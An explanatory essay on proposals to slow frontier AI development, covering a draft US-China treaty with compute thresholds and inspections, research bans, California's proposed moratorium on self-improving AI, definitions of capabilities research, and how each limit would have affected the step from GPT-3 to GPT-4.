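*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest detailed proposal. It contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop large training runs everywhere and could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could kill everyone.

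The treaty would treat any process that optimises a model's weights as a training run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. What a developer may do depends on the amount of computing:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

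Before a run in the middle band, the developer's government would report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP to an international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Both would have to agree in writing before training began. The body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

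To make secret training runs difficult, countries would move large groups of AI chips to declared sites within 120 days. The limit for an undeclared group is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24.

The most controversial part is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, what took 10^24 FLOP when the treaty began would take 10^22 after:

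log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

After that, anyone could train such a model without telling the inspectors, so the treaty would restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

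The ban on improving methods is hard to enforce because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect new ideas. It also doesn't cover techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, such as better prompting, so developers could still get more out of existing models. But the calculation shows why limits on computing can't stay effective for long without some limit on methods or regular cuts to the thresholds.

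### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei wants a slower pace but rejects a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Scher and colleagues accept part of the first argument. They estimate that an American pause on its own might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they want a treaty, though they admit the political will for one doesn't exist yet. They disagree much more with the safety argument. They think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

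A slowdown of a few months would help whichever view is right, by giving companies time to do the safety work properly if Amodei is right, or governments time to negotiate if Scher and colleagues are. But if people mistake a slowdown for a solution, it could reduce the pressure for a treaty, and critics like Häggström have reason to worry about that.

Some Californian legislators want to go further than SB 27. A package introduced on the same day as that bill includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A state moratorium would be a smaller version of a national pause and would share its weakness, although several of the leading companies are based in California. A federal law could also override it. The draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's new proposals, according to Newsweek.

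### What counts as AI research

A moratorium on self-improving AI needs a definition of self-improvement, and there isn't an agreed one. Lorica distinguishes a model that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. He is unsure what a ban would prohibit, and asks whether it would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result.

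Waiting periods and limits on computing avoid part of this problem. An official enforcing a cap has to decide whether a group of chips is doing research, but not whether that research amounts to self-improvement. A waiting period depends on the date of the last change to the weights, which is in the developer's records. But somebody still has to decide which uses the waiting period forbids. For example, an engineer might use a new model to speed up software that serves both customers and experiments. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27's definition is good but may be too vague to enforce.

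Safety research makes it harder to define what counts as capabilities research. The post-training that made GPT-4 safer also made it easier to direct, and therefore easier to sell. Anthropic's voluntary wait applies to research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so if two researchers ran the same experiment, one to improve capabilities and the other for safety, only the first would break the rule.

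The AI Futures Project proposes that companies use a minimum share of their computing for safety work and publish all the code and results from it, with limited exceptions. Auditors would not have to judge whether the work was really about safety, because a company that used this computing to make its models more capable would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. The same rule could work well for a cap, though some safety research would need an exception because it shows how to defeat safeguards.

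No definition of frontier research will settle every case, so a regulator could instead publish a list of uses that always count, such as designing training runs or choosing training data for the next large model, and let developers ask in advance about anything else. Evaluators inside the companies could then check how staff use new models.

### The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 under each limit

In 2022, people did nearly all of OpenAI's research, so waiting periods would hardly have affected GPT-4. A 90-day wait on GPT-3 would have ended long before GPT-4's training began. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained in early 2022, might still have been in its waiting period then. But OpenAI mainly used that run to find faults in its training system, and a wait wouldn't have stopped its engineers from fixing them. The AI Futures Project's nine-month restriction would have made little difference either.

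A cap on research computing would have severely constrained OpenAI, if the law had covered a company of its size. OpenAI had little revenue and must have used most of its computing for research. If that share was 90% and the cap was 50%, OpenAI would have had to cut its research computing by a factor of 1.8. Applied evenly, the cut would have extended GPT-4's reported 95 days of training to 171. Leaving only 5% for other work, as in the AI Futures example, would have been close to a ban. If GPT-4 had needed all of OpenAI's computing for 95 days, training it with 5% would have taken more than five years.

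A limit on inputs such as training compute most directly restricts the size of the step between models. The 65-fold increase in compute took 27 months, from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022, or about 6.4-fold a year. If growth had been limited to fourfold a year from GPT-3's level, OpenAI could have used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by August 2022, a third of GPT-4's total. It would have had to wait until about May 2023 to use the full amount.

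Whether GPT-4 exceeded a limit on capability growth would have depended on the test. It did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but slightly worse on the AMC 10 mathematics competition. Officials would have had to choose the tests before anyone knew which scores would improve.

The draft treaty would have prohibited GPT-4. By the reported figures, GPT-4's training run would have passed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on its fifth day. Even GPT-3 would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and its largest legal successor could have used only about three times as much computation.

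However, Scher and colleagues chose that limit with the training methods of 2025 in mind. At the rate of progress they use, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in August 2025 would match one trained with 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, in August 2022. That is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-4, so even this treaty would allow a new model of about GPT-4's ability.
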